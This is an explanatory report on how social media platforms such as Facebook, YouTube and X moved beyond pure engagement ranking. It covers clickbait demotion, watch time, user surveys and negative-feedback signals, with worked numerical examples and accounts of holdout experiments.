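# How social media platforms added surveys, quality scores and negative feedback to engagement-ranked feeds

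## How a feed is ranked and what a non-engagement signal is

A social media feed is the scrolling list of posts or videos that people see when they open an app such as Facebook, Instagram, X or YouTube. Most people have more posts waiting than they can view in one visit, so the company that runs the app has to decide what to show first. Facebook, Instagram and Twitter (now X) once put the newest post on top. All three later moved to ranked feeds, in which software scores every available post for each viewer and shows the highest-scoring posts first.

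This software is usually described as maximising engagement, which means any action a user takes on an item, such as a click, a like, a comment, a share or time spent watching. Researchers often describe it similarly. In Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026), an article about a study of 715 X users, the study's first author, Ziv Epstein, explains that platforms use engagement as their primary measure of interest because it is easy to measure.

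Engagement is the primary basis for ranking feeds, but not the only one. For *Ranking Content On Signals Other Than User Engagement*, Hendrix (2024) interviewed two researchers who study feed ranking. Ravi Iyer, who spent about four and a half years at Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, said that the dominant terms in ranking had always been engagement and still were. Jonathan Stray of the University of California, Berkeley, said that nobody had ranked by engagement alone since about 2014 or 2015. Since the early 2010s, the large platforms have added answers to user surveys, scores that push down clickbait, and records of what people hide or report. These are non-engagement signals, meaning anything a platform uses in ranking other than a prediction of engagement. How much they change a feed depends on how the platform calculates its ranking scores.

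### From candidates to a sorted list

The software builds a new ranked feed each time someone opens the app. It gathers candidate posts, predicts what the viewer would do with each one, combines those predictions into a single score per post, and sorts the posts by score.

On Facebook, the candidates are recent posts from the viewer's friends, Pages they follow and Groups they have joined, except posts Meta has flagged as breaking its rules. Meta calls this set the viewer's inventory. According to the description X (2026) published with its code, the "For You" feed mixes posts from accounts the viewer follows with posts from accounts the viewer doesn't follow. To find the second group, a model turns the viewer's history and every post into lists of numbers and picks the posts whose numbers best match the viewer's. Filters then remove duplicates, old posts, posts the viewer has already seen,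 and anything from accounts the viewer has blocked or muted.

The next step is to predict how the viewer will respond to each post. Meta uses thousands of pieces of data, including how long the viewer tends to look at photos, how often the viewer interacts with a given friend, what share of the people who saw the post clicked on it, and the phone's battery level. More than 100 models turn these data into forecasts, such as a 5% chance that the viewer will comment on the post. Meta also calls the raw data "signals", but this report classifies signals by what the model forecasts, so a battery level that helps to forecast a click is not a non-engagement signal. X makes all its predictions with one large neural network, which produces 15 probabilities for each post.

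The formula that combines the forecasts is the value function. In its simplest form it is a weighted sum:

score(u, i) = w₁ · P₁(u, i) + w₂ · P₂(u, i) + … + wₙ · Pₙ(u, i)

Here u is the user, i is the item, P₁(u, i) is the predicted probability that the user takes action 1 (a click, say) on the item, and w₁ is how much that prediction counts, called its weight. X gives the same formula for its own feed, with positive weights for likes, reposts and shares and negative weights for blocks, mutes and reports, so a post that the viewer would probably report loses points.

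Few steps remain after the posts are sorted. X lowers the scores of repeated posts by one author, and Meta avoids showing several posts from the same Group in a row. Meta next adds recommended posts from outside the viewer's connections, and then advertisements.

Real value functions are more complicated than the formula. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) is the fullest public account of industry practice. It was written after a closed one-day workshop with people from seven large platforms and former employees of an eighth. Some of its authors work for such platforms, and much of its public evidence comes from internal Facebook documents that former product manager Frances Haugen leaked in 2021. It describes a core that is typically a linear combination of engagement predictions, to which platforms often add hundreds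 of extra terms and adjustments that depend on context. Meta likewise varies each prediction's influence by person and by type of post. For someone who never presses "like", reading time may be the better guide.

Nobody has a settled method for choosing the weights. To find the weights that best keep users coming back, a company can test different values on live users, but each test has to be large and long, so it can try only a few of the possible combinations. It can also look for patterns in past behaviour. Those data are plentiful, but people who comment a lot differ from people who don't in ways that are hard to correct for. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?* notes that platforms change their weights frequently, and that Twitter had already updated its published file once since releasing the code. Kumari's *X opens algorithm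 to public that determines how posts are ranked, filtered* reported in August 2026 that X had released a much larger body of code, including parameters that weigh the different signals. X did not release the systems that predict whether a post breaks its rules.

### Three posts and a survey

A small example with invented numbers shows what a weight does. A viewer has three candidate posts: a piece of clickbait, a how-to article and a political quarrel. The platform gives a click a weight of 1 and a comment a weight of 5, in line with the view at the workshop that high-effort actions tend to matter more for whether users return. It also has an estimate of the chance that this viewer, if asked, would call the post worthwhile. (Platforms put such questions to a small sample of users and train a model to estimate everyone else's answers.)

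| Post | P(click) | P(comment) | P(says worthwhile) | Engagement only | Survey weight 0.5 | Survey weight 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clickbait | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| How-to article | 0.15 | 0.01 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.55 | 0.90 |
| Political quarrel | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.30 | 0.52 | 0.67 | 0.82 |

The quarrel ranks first on engagement alone. Its score is 1 × 0.12 + 5 × 0.08 = 0.52, mostly from comments. The clickbait is second at 0.40. The article is third at 0.20, although it is the post this viewer would be most likely to call worthwhile.

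No set of positive engagement weights ranks the article above the clickbait. The viewer is half as likely to click on the article and half as likely to comment on it, so it always scores exactly half as much. Cutting the comment weight from 5 to 1 moves the quarrel out of first place, but the clickbait replaces it, with a score of 0.32 against 0.20 for the quarrel and 0.16 for the article. To rank the article above the clickbait, the platform needs another kind of information.

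Adding the survey prediction to the score can change the order. The article passes the clickbait for second place once the survey weight exceeds 0.4, and it passes the quarrel for first place above 0.8. A company that set the weight at 0.3 could truthfully announce that it now ranks by what users call worthwhile, yet these three posts would appear in the same order as before. We therefore learn rather little from news that a platform "uses surveys" unless we also know the weight.

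Other signals would change the list differently. If the platform halves the engagement score of anything a classifier marks as clickbait, the clickbait falls to 0.20, level with the article, and the quarrel stays first. Suppose instead that the platform predicts a 4% chance that the viewer will hide the quarrel and no chance of hiding the others, and gives a hide a weight of −10. The quarrel then loses 0.40 and falls to last place with 0.12. Because hides are rare, they need a large weight to affect the ranking much.

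### Six kinds of metric

Cunningham and colleagues sort the things that platforms measure into six kinds.

| Kind of metric | Definition | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Retention | Whether a user actively chooses to use the platform | Daily or monthly active users, sessions |
| Engagement | An action by a user on an item | Click, like, comment, share, watch time |
| Quality metric | A score for an item, whoever views it, with a clear good or bad direction | Spam, toxicity or informativeness score |
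| Item-level survey | An answer to a question about one item | "Is this post worth your time?" |
| User-level survey | An answer about overall experience or attitude | Satisfaction with the platform, well-being |
| User control | A setting or button that governs what the feed will show | Follow, block, mute a word, "see less like this" |

Retention and user-level surveys describe a person, so neither can go directly into a formula that scores one post. A platform that cares about them has to use the other four kinds of signal as proxies. Quality scores may come from paid raters, from classifiers trained on the raters' labels, or from hand-written rules. A post's quality score is the same for every viewer, whereas a survey prediction is usually personal. The model may predict that one viewer will find a cat video worthwhile and another will find it a waste of time.

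Surveys also differ from buttons in who answers. A platform surveys a random sample of users about a random sample of posts. Anyone can press "like" or "report" at any time, so organised groups can push a post up or down, and a small share of users accounts for most of the presses, which skews the data. Surveys sample better but collect few responses, and their results shift with the wording of the question.

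Some signals are hard to classify. Cunningham and colleagues count a "like" as engagement rather than a control because other people can see it and it does not directly set what appears in the feed. Platforms have used the words "see more" and "see less" for both survey questions and controls. Negative feedback is the hardest to classify. X's list of engagement predictions from May 2026 includes the chances that a viewer will press "not interested", block, mute or report, alongside likes and replies. It does not include a predicted survey answer. Cunningham and colleagues class blocks and reports as user controls, so X's formula contains non-engagement signals by their definition but not by X's own wording. Their broader definition is more useful because a report and a like give opposite information about whether the viewer wants the post, even if they look similar as data.

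Meta's public list is more varied. It groups the most common predictions by how well they indicate that a post will be valuable. Almost all the predictions in the top group are about engagement, such as clicking, commenting, sharing or watching. An exception is the chance that the viewer wants to see more or less from the person or Page behind the post. The chance that the viewer will find the post worth their time is in a lower group, as is the chance that they will hide it, which Meta uses to reduce the post's distribution. The list supports both Iyer and Stray, since it includes other signals but engagement dominates.

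### What "maximises" can mean

Even when the metrics are clear, "the platform maximises engagement" can mean at least four things, because companies set objectives at four levels. Cunningham and colleagues name these levels as follows.

A topline objective is a goal for a whole company or team, such as daily active users, revenue, or a low share of views going to posts that break the rules. A holdback objective is a team goal over roughly 6 to 12 months, which the company measures against a holdout. A holdout is a random group of users who do not receive a change, or a series of changes, that everyone else receives. Some holdouts last for years. Because the group is random, a later difference in behaviour between it and other users is good evidence of what the changes did.

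A team uses a launch objective to decide whether to release a single feature, usually after an experiment of one or two weeks. Typical measures are changes in clicks, quality, or impressions (the number of posts users see). The value function objective, at the lowest level, consists of the predictions inside the ranking formula, such as the chance of a click.

A company can have a different goal at each level. Its overall goal might be daily active users, while it judges its ranking team by the holdout, approves features on two weeks of impressions, and sorts the feed by predicted clicks and comments. "It maximises clicks" would then be a nearly accurate description of the ranking formula, but the company's overall goal would still be daily active users. The value function in the worked example has no term for retention, yet every weight in it could have been chosen to improve retention.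 The goals can also conflict. A change that reduces clicks in the first two weeks but brings people back over the following year looks like a failure in the launch experiment and a success in the holdout.

Public arguments about platforms often confuse a company's topline goal with the measures it uses to approve features and the terms in its ranking formula. Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin, in *Here's What the Facebook Papers Say About the Ranking Algorithms*, recall that Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, denied before Congress that increasing the time people spend on their feeds had ever been Facebook's goal. They find this hard to reconcile with Meta's filings, in which the company warns investors that revenue may suffer if users become less engaged. The filings show that Meta has a strong financial interest in engagement, but not whether time spent played any of these three roles, and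 Zuckerberg denied only that it was the goal.

### Why platforms rank by engagement at all

Platforms rank by engagement partly because every visit produces clicks and viewing times, at no extra cost, for nearly every user. But the main reason is that ranked feeds keep people coming back. Stray defends the practice by arguing that people do spend more time on things that matter to them, and that someone who returns to a product for months or years is probably getting something out of it.

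Several platforms told the workshop that, in long experiments, users given a chronological feed spent substantially less time on the platform and were less likely to keep using it, with effects lasting months or years. The workshop was confidential, so these reports don't include names or figures, and less data is publicly available.

Facebook ran one such test in February 2018. *Facebook Removed The News Feed Algorithm In An Experiment* (Kantrowitz, 2021) revealed it, drawing on the leaked documents. A researcher at the company almost entirely switched off ranking for 0.05% of users, who received a mostly chronological feed. Cunningham and colleagues report that time spent had fallen by 3% after 10 days and was still falling when the experiment ended. The drop was modest, but the downward trend suggests that a longer test would have found a larger effect, though it is unclear how much larger.

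Techdirt's *When Facebook Turned Off Its News Feed Algorithm* (2021), which quotes Kantrowitz's report at length, lists other results from the same test. Engagement dropped sharply, users hid 50% more posts, and they saw twice as many posts from public pages they did not follow, often because a friend had commented on them. People also scrolled longer in search of something interesting and saw more advertisements, so Facebook earned more from them. Techdirt concludes that they spent more time on the site, which does not fit the 3% fall. Most likely, people scrolled more but did less of everything else, such as reading, watching and commenting, so their total time fell. Facebook still did not abandon ranking for the extra advertising money. Techdirt raises the possibility that annoyed users would eventually have left, and Facebook would have lost the revenue from them.

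Twitter's evidence covers a much longer period. When the company introduced its ranked timeline in 2016, it kept a holdout group of users on the chronological one. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2022 paper by Bandy and Lazovich in which the holdout group had about 38% fewer impressions (posts seen) per day. Impressions don't measure retention, since a person can visit every day and scroll less each time, but novelty is unlikely to explain a gap that large years after the change. Guess and colleagues (2023), in *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes*, also found that consenting Facebook and Instagram users spent much less time on the platforms when moved to chronological feeds during the 2020 US election.

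Cameron and colleagues describe an internal Facebook presentation from May 2018 titled "Is Ranking Good?" The employee who wrote it called the evidence in favour of ranking "extensive, and nearly universal" and said that usage drops immediately wherever the company turns ranking off. But the employee also thought ranking had a downside that would not show up in usage figures. A ranked feed rarely shows people posts from acquaintances with whom they share no interests, so they have little reason not to add those acquaintances as friends. As friend lists grow, the employee argued, friendship on the site means less and people share fewer personal things. Colleagues disagreed in the comments.

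That kind of harm would be hard to detect in an experiment on individual viewers. The chronological-feed tests measured the effects on people whose feeds changed, but not on their friends or on authors who might have posted differently if everyone's feed had changed.

These tests also didn't compare pure engagement ranking with a pure chronological feed. The ranked feeds were the companies' full production systems, which already included quality scores and other non-engagement terms. The chronological feeds typically kept some quality filters and some rules to vary what people saw, and Facebook's 2018 test kept both. So the 3% and the 38% are good evidence that ranking as the companies practised it holds people's attention better than time order does. They don't show how much of the difference comes from the engagement predictions and how much from the other terms. To separate the two, a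 company has to keep the engagement predictions and add or remove the other terms one at a time.

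## Clicks, watch time and the demotion of clickbait, 2011–2017

Facebook and YouTube have each run a test of that kind on ranking terms that demote clickbait and similar material. Before adding those terms, both companies relied heavily on clicks and found that doing so favored misleading titles.

### Why clicks reward misleading titles

People decide whether to click on an item before they see its content, so a click measures how good the item looks. A system that maximises clicks will therefore favour whatever looks best. *Ranking by engagement* (2023), an essay by a former platform economist, compares this to selling apples by appearance alone, which would fill the shops with beautiful, bland apples. The problem is small for jokes and photographs, which people can judge at a glance, but larger for news and advice, because a headline doesn't show whether the story is true.

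Newspapers and broadcasters had a reason to avoid clickbait. On Science Friday in 2016, the journalist Will Oremus pointed out that they used to make their money from loyal subscribers and regular viewers, who would leave if headlines kept misleading them. A website that depends on clicks from Facebook has less reason to avoid it, because its readers may never return anyway.

*Ranking by engagement* uses a small model to suggest that clickbait remains a problem even though readers learn to distrust headlines that seem too good. In the model, each headline has an appeal s, and a reader who clicks gets a benefit of s if the publisher is honest and nothing if the publisher is dishonest. Honest publishers can use only the true stories they have, while dishonest publishers can write anything and choose whatever draws the most clicks. As false headlines pile up at one level of appeal, readers trust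 that level less, and the dishonest publishers move to another. This continues until every kind of headline they write offers readers the same expected benefit, κ, so the share of true headlines at each of those levels is κ/s. Headlines with appeal below κ are all true, but half are false at 2κ and three quarters are false at 4κ.

Readers in this model are as sceptical as they should be, but the most appealing headlines are still the least reliable. Readers would be better off if the platform also ranked by a separate estimate of quality. The model is a sketch with no data behind it, but it gives a reason why platforms could not simply wait for users to become more sceptical.

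In 2011, YouTube had a problem with misleading thumbnails. Cristos Goodrow, the engineer who took over its search and recommendations early that year, described it in an interview for Business Insider's *The 'terrifying' moment in 2012 when YouTube changed its entire philosophy* (2015). Someone looking for footage of a recent fight would click on a picture of a punch, find a man in his living room talking about the fight, and try another video. The system counted every click as a success, so a frustrated viewer who tried five videos looked five times as valuable as one who found the fight at once.

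### YouTube moves to watch time

On 15 March 2012 YouTube replaced views with watch time as the deciding factor in what it recommended. Views fell by about 20% in a single day. Goodrow had needed six months to win the argument for the change, according to *OKR's, YouTube and the Danger of Unintended Consequences*, which draws on a book by the investor John Doerr.

YouTube explained its reasoning in a 2012 post, *Why We Focus on Watch Time*. It had previously designed its search and suggestion features to increase views, which rewarded videos that attracted clicks. The company gave cleavage in thumbnails as an example. It designed the new features to increase the time a viewer would go on to spend on YouTube, including time spent on later videos. YouTube took longer viewing as a sign that people were happier with what they had found, and noted that it would also bring in more revenue for video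 makers. Longer viewing also brought in more revenue for YouTube, because it left room for more ads.

In an interview with WNYC Studios about the "Reply Girls", uploaders who had gamed YouTube's suggestions, Goodrow compared the change to shopping for a camera. A salesperson can tell you which model most people buy, but it would be more useful to know how much the buyers liked it afterwards. The comparison slightly overstates what watch time measures. Buyers who say how much they liked a camera are answering a survey, whereas watch time is closer to a record of how long they kept using it.

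An example with invented numbers shows what the change could and could not fix.

| Video | Chance of a click | Minutes watched after a click | Expected minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Man talking about the fight | 0.20 | 0.3 | 0.06 |
| Footage of the fight | 0.10 | 5 | 0.50 |
| Compilation that the viewer later regrets watching | 0.12 | 10 | 1.20 |

Ranking by clicks puts the video of the man in his living room first. Ranking by expected minutes puts it last, which is an improvement, but the compilation now ranks above the footage. Watch time is still a measure of engagement. It records how long someone watched, but not whether they found the time well spent. Goodrow acknowledged this in a 2021 post for YouTube, writing that "not all watchtime is equal" and recalling staying up late watching random videos when he could have been learning a language. By then YouTube was also asking viewers to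 rate videos with stars. The Los Angeles Times (2019) had already reported that the company was trying to define a measure of "quality watch time".

The public evidence that the change led people to watch for longer is good, but the evidence that it led them to visit more often is thin. Business Insider reports that about as many people visited the site as before and that they watched for longer. By May 2012 average watch time had reached four minutes, up from one minute a year earlier, though other changes YouTube made during that year may have contributed. Cunningham and colleagues credit the switch with a long-term increase in retention, but the 2021 post by Goodrow that they cite gives only the 20% fall in views and has no figure for retention.

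Some video makers who had earned a living from misleading videos soon called Goodrow to complain, and one said he would have to go back to work. Others tried to game the new measure. YouTube had to explain that shortening videos so that more viewers reached the end would not help, because the system measured the length of the whole viewing session. Padding them would not necessarily help either, since bored viewers leave.

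### Facebook asks what quality means

Facebook started by asking thousands of people what made a good post from a Page, the public profile of a business, publisher or other organisation. Kacholia described the survey in *Showing More High Quality Content* in August 2013. The questions included whether the post was timely, whether it came from a source respondents would trust, whether they would complain about seeing it, and whether it was an attempt to game the feed, for instance by begging for likes.

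Facebook used the survey results to build a machine-learning model that drew on more than a thousand factors, such as how often people hid a Page's posts, how complete the Page's profile was, and whether its fans overlapped with those of Pages already known to be good. Facebook then added the model's output as a factor in each post's ranking score. The survey therefore shaped the ranking indirectly. Thousands of people helped define quality, and the model used other data to apply that definition to millions of Pages. Kacholia does not specify whether the survey answers were used as training labels or only to guide the choice of labels.

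Facebook tried the new ranking on 21 million users for one week. They liked, commented on and shared the high-quality posts significantly more, and they hid fewer stories overall. Kacholia expected a small effect on most Pages and told publishers to keep making good posts and to optimise for "engagement and reach".

Four months later, in December 2013, Kacholia and Ji announced in *Helping You Find More News to Talk About* that Facebook would pay closer attention to how often people clicked on articles from their phones. Facebook again justified the change with surveys, in which people on average preferred links to high-quality articles over the latest meme. But a click alone doesn't show whether an article is good, and by the following summer Facebook was correcting for this.

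### The 2014 clickbait tests

In August 2014, El-Arini and Tang acknowledged in *News Feed FYI* that headlines that withhold information get many clicks, and that those clicks moved such posts higher in the feed and showed them to more people. They cited a survey in which, 80% of the time, people preferred headlines that helped them decide whether to read the article before they had to click.

The survey justified demoting clickbait, but its figure could not be used in the ranking because it described headlines in general and gave no information about any particular post. Facebook continued to rank by behaviour and added two tests. The first measured how long people stayed away after clicking on a link, on the theory that someone who came straight back was disappointed. The second compared the number of clicks with the number of likes, comments and shares. If an article drew many clicks but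 few of these responses, it had probably not been worth the visit.

Both tests are sensible but have obvious flaws. A reader who wants to know when a match starts can get the answer in five seconds and return satisfied. An article about haemorrhoids may help everyone who opens it and collect no likes. The method also involves a delay, since some people have to click on a clickbait story before Facebook can learn that it is clickbait. A publisher could in principle lengthen visits without improving an article by splitting it over many slow pages.

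The same announcement contained a second change, which favoured links in Facebook's standard format over links in photo captions. El-Arini and Tang supported this change by reporting that the standard format got twice as many clicks. Facebook still treated clicks as a sign of what people wanted, but it had started to discount some of them.

### The headline classifiers of 2016 and 2017

Two years later, Peysakhovich and Hendrix wrote in *Further Reducing Clickbait in Feed* (2016) that the behavioural tests had helped but that Pages were still relying on clickbait. Adam Mosseri, who ran the News Feed, told Reuters that Facebook received thousands of complaints a day (*Facebook's News Feed to show fewer 'clickbait' headlines*, The Express Tribune, 2016).

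Facebook's new approach was to examine the headline itself. Staff sorted tens of thousands of headlines by whether they withheld information that readers needed to understand what the article was about, and whether they exaggerated. For example, "You'll Never Believe Who Tripped and Fell on the Red Carpet…" withholds who fell, while "Apples Are Actually Bad For You?!" exaggerates, because apples are bad only for people who eat too many. Reviewers checked one another's decisions. The software then learned which phrases are common in clickbait and rare elsewhere, much as an email spam filter does.

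This was a true quality score, which Facebook could calculate before anyone clicked. Users' complaints had prompted the work, but employees supplied the labels, so the ranking now used the staff's definition of clickbait and still used no survey answers.

At first Facebook penalised whole Pages and web domains that consistently posted clickbait, and lifted the penalty if they stopped. *New Updates to Reduce Clickbait Headlines* (Babu, Liu and Zhang, 2017) announced in May 2017 that the penalty would also apply to individual posts. Digiday pointed out that the earlier rule had targeted content farms, whereas Facebook could now also penalise a respectable newspaper for a single bad headline. Facebook also split its classifier into one for headlines that withhold information and one for headlines that exaggerate, because it had found that it detected the two better separately. Staff categorised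 hundreds of thousands of headlines for this version. Facebook began testing in other languages that spring, but did not add Hindi, Turkish and Russian until July 2018, or Indonesian and Bengali until that December.

A headline classifier doesn't assess the page behind the link, so in May 2017 Facebook also began to demote links to pages with little substantive content and many disruptive or shocking advertisements (Fortune, 2017). Such sites are often called ad farms. Greg Marra, a product manager for the feed, told the trade publication Marketing Land that the company was looking for pop-ups that cover the article, sexualised advertisements, and "toenail fungus stuff" (quoted in Poynter, 2017).

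Facebook added two more rules that summer. In June, it limited the reach of people who frequently posted links to clickbait, according to Fortune's *Facebook Is Changing Its News Feed Algorithm Again* (2017). In August, Hamodi, Bokhari and Zhang (2017) announced in *Taking Action Against Video Clickbait* that Facebook would demote pictures with a fake play button and "videos" that consisted of one still image. Spammers had evidently noticed that pictures could attract clicks as clickbait phrases did, and a filter that looks for phrases can't catch pictures.

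Clickbait operators also still had a financial incentive to seek clicks. MIT Technology Review's *How Facebook and Google fund global misinformation* (2021) found that the two companies were paying millions of dollars in advertising money to clickbait operators around the world, years after Facebook's demotions began. Demotion makes clickbait less profitable, but the platform's own payments for it work against that effect.

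### Posts that beg for likes

Under the clickbait rules, Pages could still easily raise a post's score by asking followers to engage with it. In October 2017, the small Facebook Page of Weston Cricket Club reached more than 2,000 people with a post that did this. Its ordinary updates rarely reached 200, according to Staffordshire University's *Facebook, Engagement Baiting, And What Not To Do…* (2018). One post proves little, but people who run Pages would probably notice a tenfold difference.

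Nieman Lab's *Are you a low-quality web page?* (2017) reproduced Facebook's new guidelines for publishers in October 2017. To help publishers avoid clickbait, the guidelines recommended "text prompts and calls-to-action" to encourage engagement. Eight weeks later, Facebook began to demote "engagement bait", a practice similar to the one it had recommended.

In *Fighting Engagement Bait on Facebook*, Silverman and Huang (2017) defined engagement bait as posts that goad people into liking, sharing or commenting, such as "LIKE this if you're an Aries!" As with the headline classifier, staff reviewed and categorised hundreds of thousands of posts, and Facebook trained a model on their labels to detect such posts and rank them lower in the feed. Facebook again introduced the change with the phrase "people have told us", although the model relied on employees' judgments. Over the following weeks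 it phased in heavier penalties for Pages that repeatedly posted engagement bait, giving publishers time to adapt. Requests for help, advice or recommendations stayed exempt, so a Page could still ask people to circulate a report of a missing child.

The problem soon appeared outside the text of posts, and Facebook extended the demotion to comments in November 2018 and to the soundtracks of videos in January 2019. New America's *Facebook Releases Information on Algorithmic Content Ranking, but More Transparency Is Needed* describes the demotion guidelines that the company later published, which still listed both clickbait and engagement bait.

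In *Algorithms and Online News*, Chiou and Tucker (2025) estimated how the December 2017 change affected publishers. They compared Facebook referrals to 136 news sites with referrals from Twitter, which had made no such change. Referrals from Facebook fell by about 14% relative to Twitter, a result significant only at the 10% level. (The paper gives 24% in one place, a slip in subtracting 0.86 from 1.) Almost all of the effect was among the quarter of sites founded most recently, for which the estimates imply a fall of roughly 37%. Chiou and Tucker suggest that newer sites, with fewer loyal readers, had relied more on clickbait.

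They also find some evidence that sites skilled at search-engine optimisation recovered by January, either by replacing the clickbait or by finding another way around the ranking. The timing makes these explanations hard to assess. Facebook began demoting posts on 18 December, so more than half of December, the month in which the dip appears, came before the change, and the heavier Page penalties were still taking effect when the skilled sites recovered. Their evidence that users logged off from Facebook less often after the change is weak because it comes from only 12 observations, covering two platforms over six months.

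### What a month showed and what two years showed

Establishing whether the demotions were good for the platforms requires long tests. In what it called the "minimal integrity holdout", Facebook gave a random group of users a feed with fewer quality terms than everyone else's. Cunningham and colleagues report that disabling the clickbait and ad-farm terms had the biggest impact. After one month, the holdout group was more active by most measures, with around 0.4% more impressions. After two years, it was less active overall than users with the full set of terms.

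The quality terms slightly reduced activity on Facebook in the first month but had increased it by the end of the second year. The one-month result comes from a leaked 2019 document, and the two-year result from a 2023 book by the journalist Jeff Horwitz. Cunningham and colleagues don't give the size of the later difference, so the gain can't be compared with the early loss. The whole effect can't be attributed to demoting clickbait and ad farms, because the group also went without other terms.

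The test may understate the benefit. Publishers write for the feed that most people have, so if the demotions persuaded some of them to give up clickbait, users in the holdout saw less of it too, even though their own feeds did not demote it.

In 2015 YouTube began demoting videos that it classed as "trashy" or "tabloid-style", and tested the effect. The two published accounts of the test both come from Goodrow. In the earlier one, which Cunningham and colleagues quote from Doerr's book, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but after three months it had recovered and was higher than in a holdout group. In his 2021 post, Goodrow wrote that watch time "actually increased" by 0.5% over two and a half months, compared with having no limits, and didn't mention an initial loss.

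The two accounts are compatible if the 2021 figure is for the end of the two and a half months, with a 0.5% drop at week three and a 0.5% gain by about week eleven. If it is an average over the whole period, the later gain must have been larger, because three weeks at −0.5% would require the other eight to average about +0.9%. It is a little suspicious that the same number appears with opposite signs, and neither account includes a sample size or a margin of error. I would trust the earlier account more because it includes the unflattering result and names the comparison group.

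YouTube's test also measured watch time rather than retention. It shows that a demotion can make up for the engagement it initially loses if the company waits. Facebook's test comes closer to showing that a demotion keeps people active for years.

Either change would probably have failed an ordinary launch test of one or two weeks. The loss is immediate, because people stop seeing things they would have clicked on. The gain comes only as they slowly learn that what they click on is now more often worth it. If YouTube's watch time changed at a constant rate between the two figures, and at the same rate in the weeks before the first, it was down by about 0.6% at the end of week two and broke even around week seven. A two-week test would have shown a loss and no sign of a recovery.

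Facebook's 2013 quality model passed its one-week test because it immediately raised likes, comments and shares. Short tests favor quality terms that increase engagement right away and screen out those that reduce it at first. YouTube's switch to watch time could never have passed a test that counted views, so the company had to change what it measured before it could approve the switch.

According to *Ranking by engagement*, executives would generally accept a short-term loss of users for a larger long-term gain if someone could confidently demonstrate the gain. Teams get short-term engagement targets mainly because engagement is easier to measure. The essay reports that demoting clickbait, ad farms and copied material raised long-run retention in most of Facebook's experiments, but that demoting what it calls sensitive content, such as nudity, abuse and hyper-partisan politics, often lowers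 retention.

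## Panels and surveys become predictions of satisfaction, 2014–2019

Facebook's early surveys helped it decide which kinds of post to favour, but it still ranked each post by other data. Those data gave little sign that someone valued a post if they didn't respond to it. Chris Cox, Facebook's chief product officer, gave the example of a tragic post that a reader doesn't want to like, comment on or share, but would say really mattered if Facebook asked. He was writing to Will Oremus, whose report *Who Controls Your Facebook Feed* appeared in Slate in January 2016. By then Facebook had started asking users such questions, and within about a year both Facebook and YouTube were ranking partly by predictions of how each user would answer.

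### The Knoxville panel

In the summer of 2014, Facebook began paying several hundred people in Knoxville, Tennessee, to come to an office every day and assess their own feeds. Mosseri had set up the group, which Facebook called its feed quality panel. The company told Oremus that the location was a "historical accident" resulting from a pilot project with a subcontractor.

Time's *How a controversial feature grew into one of the most influential products* (2015) describes what Facebook's panellists did. A typical panellist rated 60 stories a day from their own feed on how interesting they were, from 1 to 5. Panellists also rearranged their feeds into the order they preferred, and Facebook calculated how far that order differed from its own. Finally, they wrote a paragraph on why they liked or disliked certain posts, and engineers often went through these paragraphs at their weekly meeting.

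Within months Facebook extended the panel to a representative sample of Americans who worked from home. In mid-2015 Time reported 30 contract workers in Knoxville and about 700 raters elsewhere in the country. According to Oremus, most of the panel lived in Knoxville until shortly before he wrote, which is hard to reconcile with Time's figures. Facebook closed the Knoxville office in late summer 2015 and started recruiting abroad.

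At first the panel mostly helped Facebook to interpret behaviour. Max Eulenstein, a product manager, suspected that people who looked at a story for a long time liked it, even if they didn't press "like", though people also stare at shocking things they would rather not have seen. The panel's ratings supported his guess. They also showed that the time someone spent on a story compared with others in their feed mattered more than the number of seconds. Facebook had to allow for slow connections too, because people waiting for a page to load can look interested. In June 2015 it used these findings to add another engagement signal to the formula that ranked everyone's feed, so that stories ranked higher if users spent more time on them.

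### Facebook asks about particular posts

A thousand panellists couldn't provide much information about any one post among billions, so Facebook also surveyed tens of thousands of ordinary users a day. In one survey, it showed people two stories that could have been in their feed and asked which they would rather see. If they picked the one Facebook would have ranked lower, the ranking needed improvement. When Oremus asked how often people's choices matched the ranking, the company would only say "sometimes".

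In December 2015, Facebook began using these answers to change where posts appeared in the feed. Tas and Chiraphadhanakul explained in *Using Surveys to Better Understand Viral Stories* (2015) that a hoax can get many comments and reshares, which the ranking would normally treat as signs of interest, even though people say they would rather see something else. Facebook now asked users to choose between a viral post and another post. If enough of them preferred the other post, Facebook could show the viral one lower in people's feeds. If they preferred the viral post, its ranking stayed the same.

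The result was a quality score that came from users rather than staff, but its uses were narrow. Facebook could collect many opinions about a post only after it went viral, when many people had already seen it. Like any quality score, it was also the same for everyone, including the minority who would have enjoyed a low-scoring post.

Facebook next used the survey signal to predict what each person would want to see. In February 2016, Zhang and Chen, in *Using Qualitative Feedback to Show Relevant Stories*, described a survey that asked, "how much did you want to see this story in your News Feed?" People answered with one to five stars. By then the panel had over a thousand members, who rated their feeds daily. Facebook had found that people reported a better experience when the top stories were ones they would both rate highly and engage with. For every story, it began to combine predictions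 of how likely the viewer was to want to see it near the top and how likely they were to like, click, comment on or share it.

Zhang and Chen warned publishers that a Page might lose traffic if people clicked on its stories more than they wanted to see them. They expected little change for most Pages and did not say how much weight the new prediction had in the ranking.

The third change, in August 2016, came after Facebook asked people why they rated some stories highly. One of the most common reasons was that the story made them feel informed. Xu, Lada and Kant reported in *Showing You More Personally Informative Stories* that Facebook then had people rate stories from one ("really not informative") to five ("really informative") and used the ratings to predict how informative each user would find each story. Recipes, film reviews and celebrity news could all count as informative. Because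 the ratings measured how informed people felt, a reader who believed a false story could sincerely give it a five.

There is little evidence that these changes helped. Mosseri told Oremus that giving surveys more weight and users more controls had increased engagement and time spent, but he offered no figures and did not separate the effects of the two changes. Lauren Scissors, who helped to run the panel, said that Facebook's ranking was getting closer to the order people would choose themselves. That is encouraging, but this was the measure the team was trying to improve, and improving it does not show whether people became more likely to come back.

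### YouTube and "valued watchtime"

YouTube started with watch time and reached a similar point. Jim McFadden, a software engineer there, had really liked a commencement speech by the novelist David Foster Wallace, but found nothing in the company's data that recorded how much. He also worried that many people felt they had wasted their evenings watching sports highlights and make-up tutorials.

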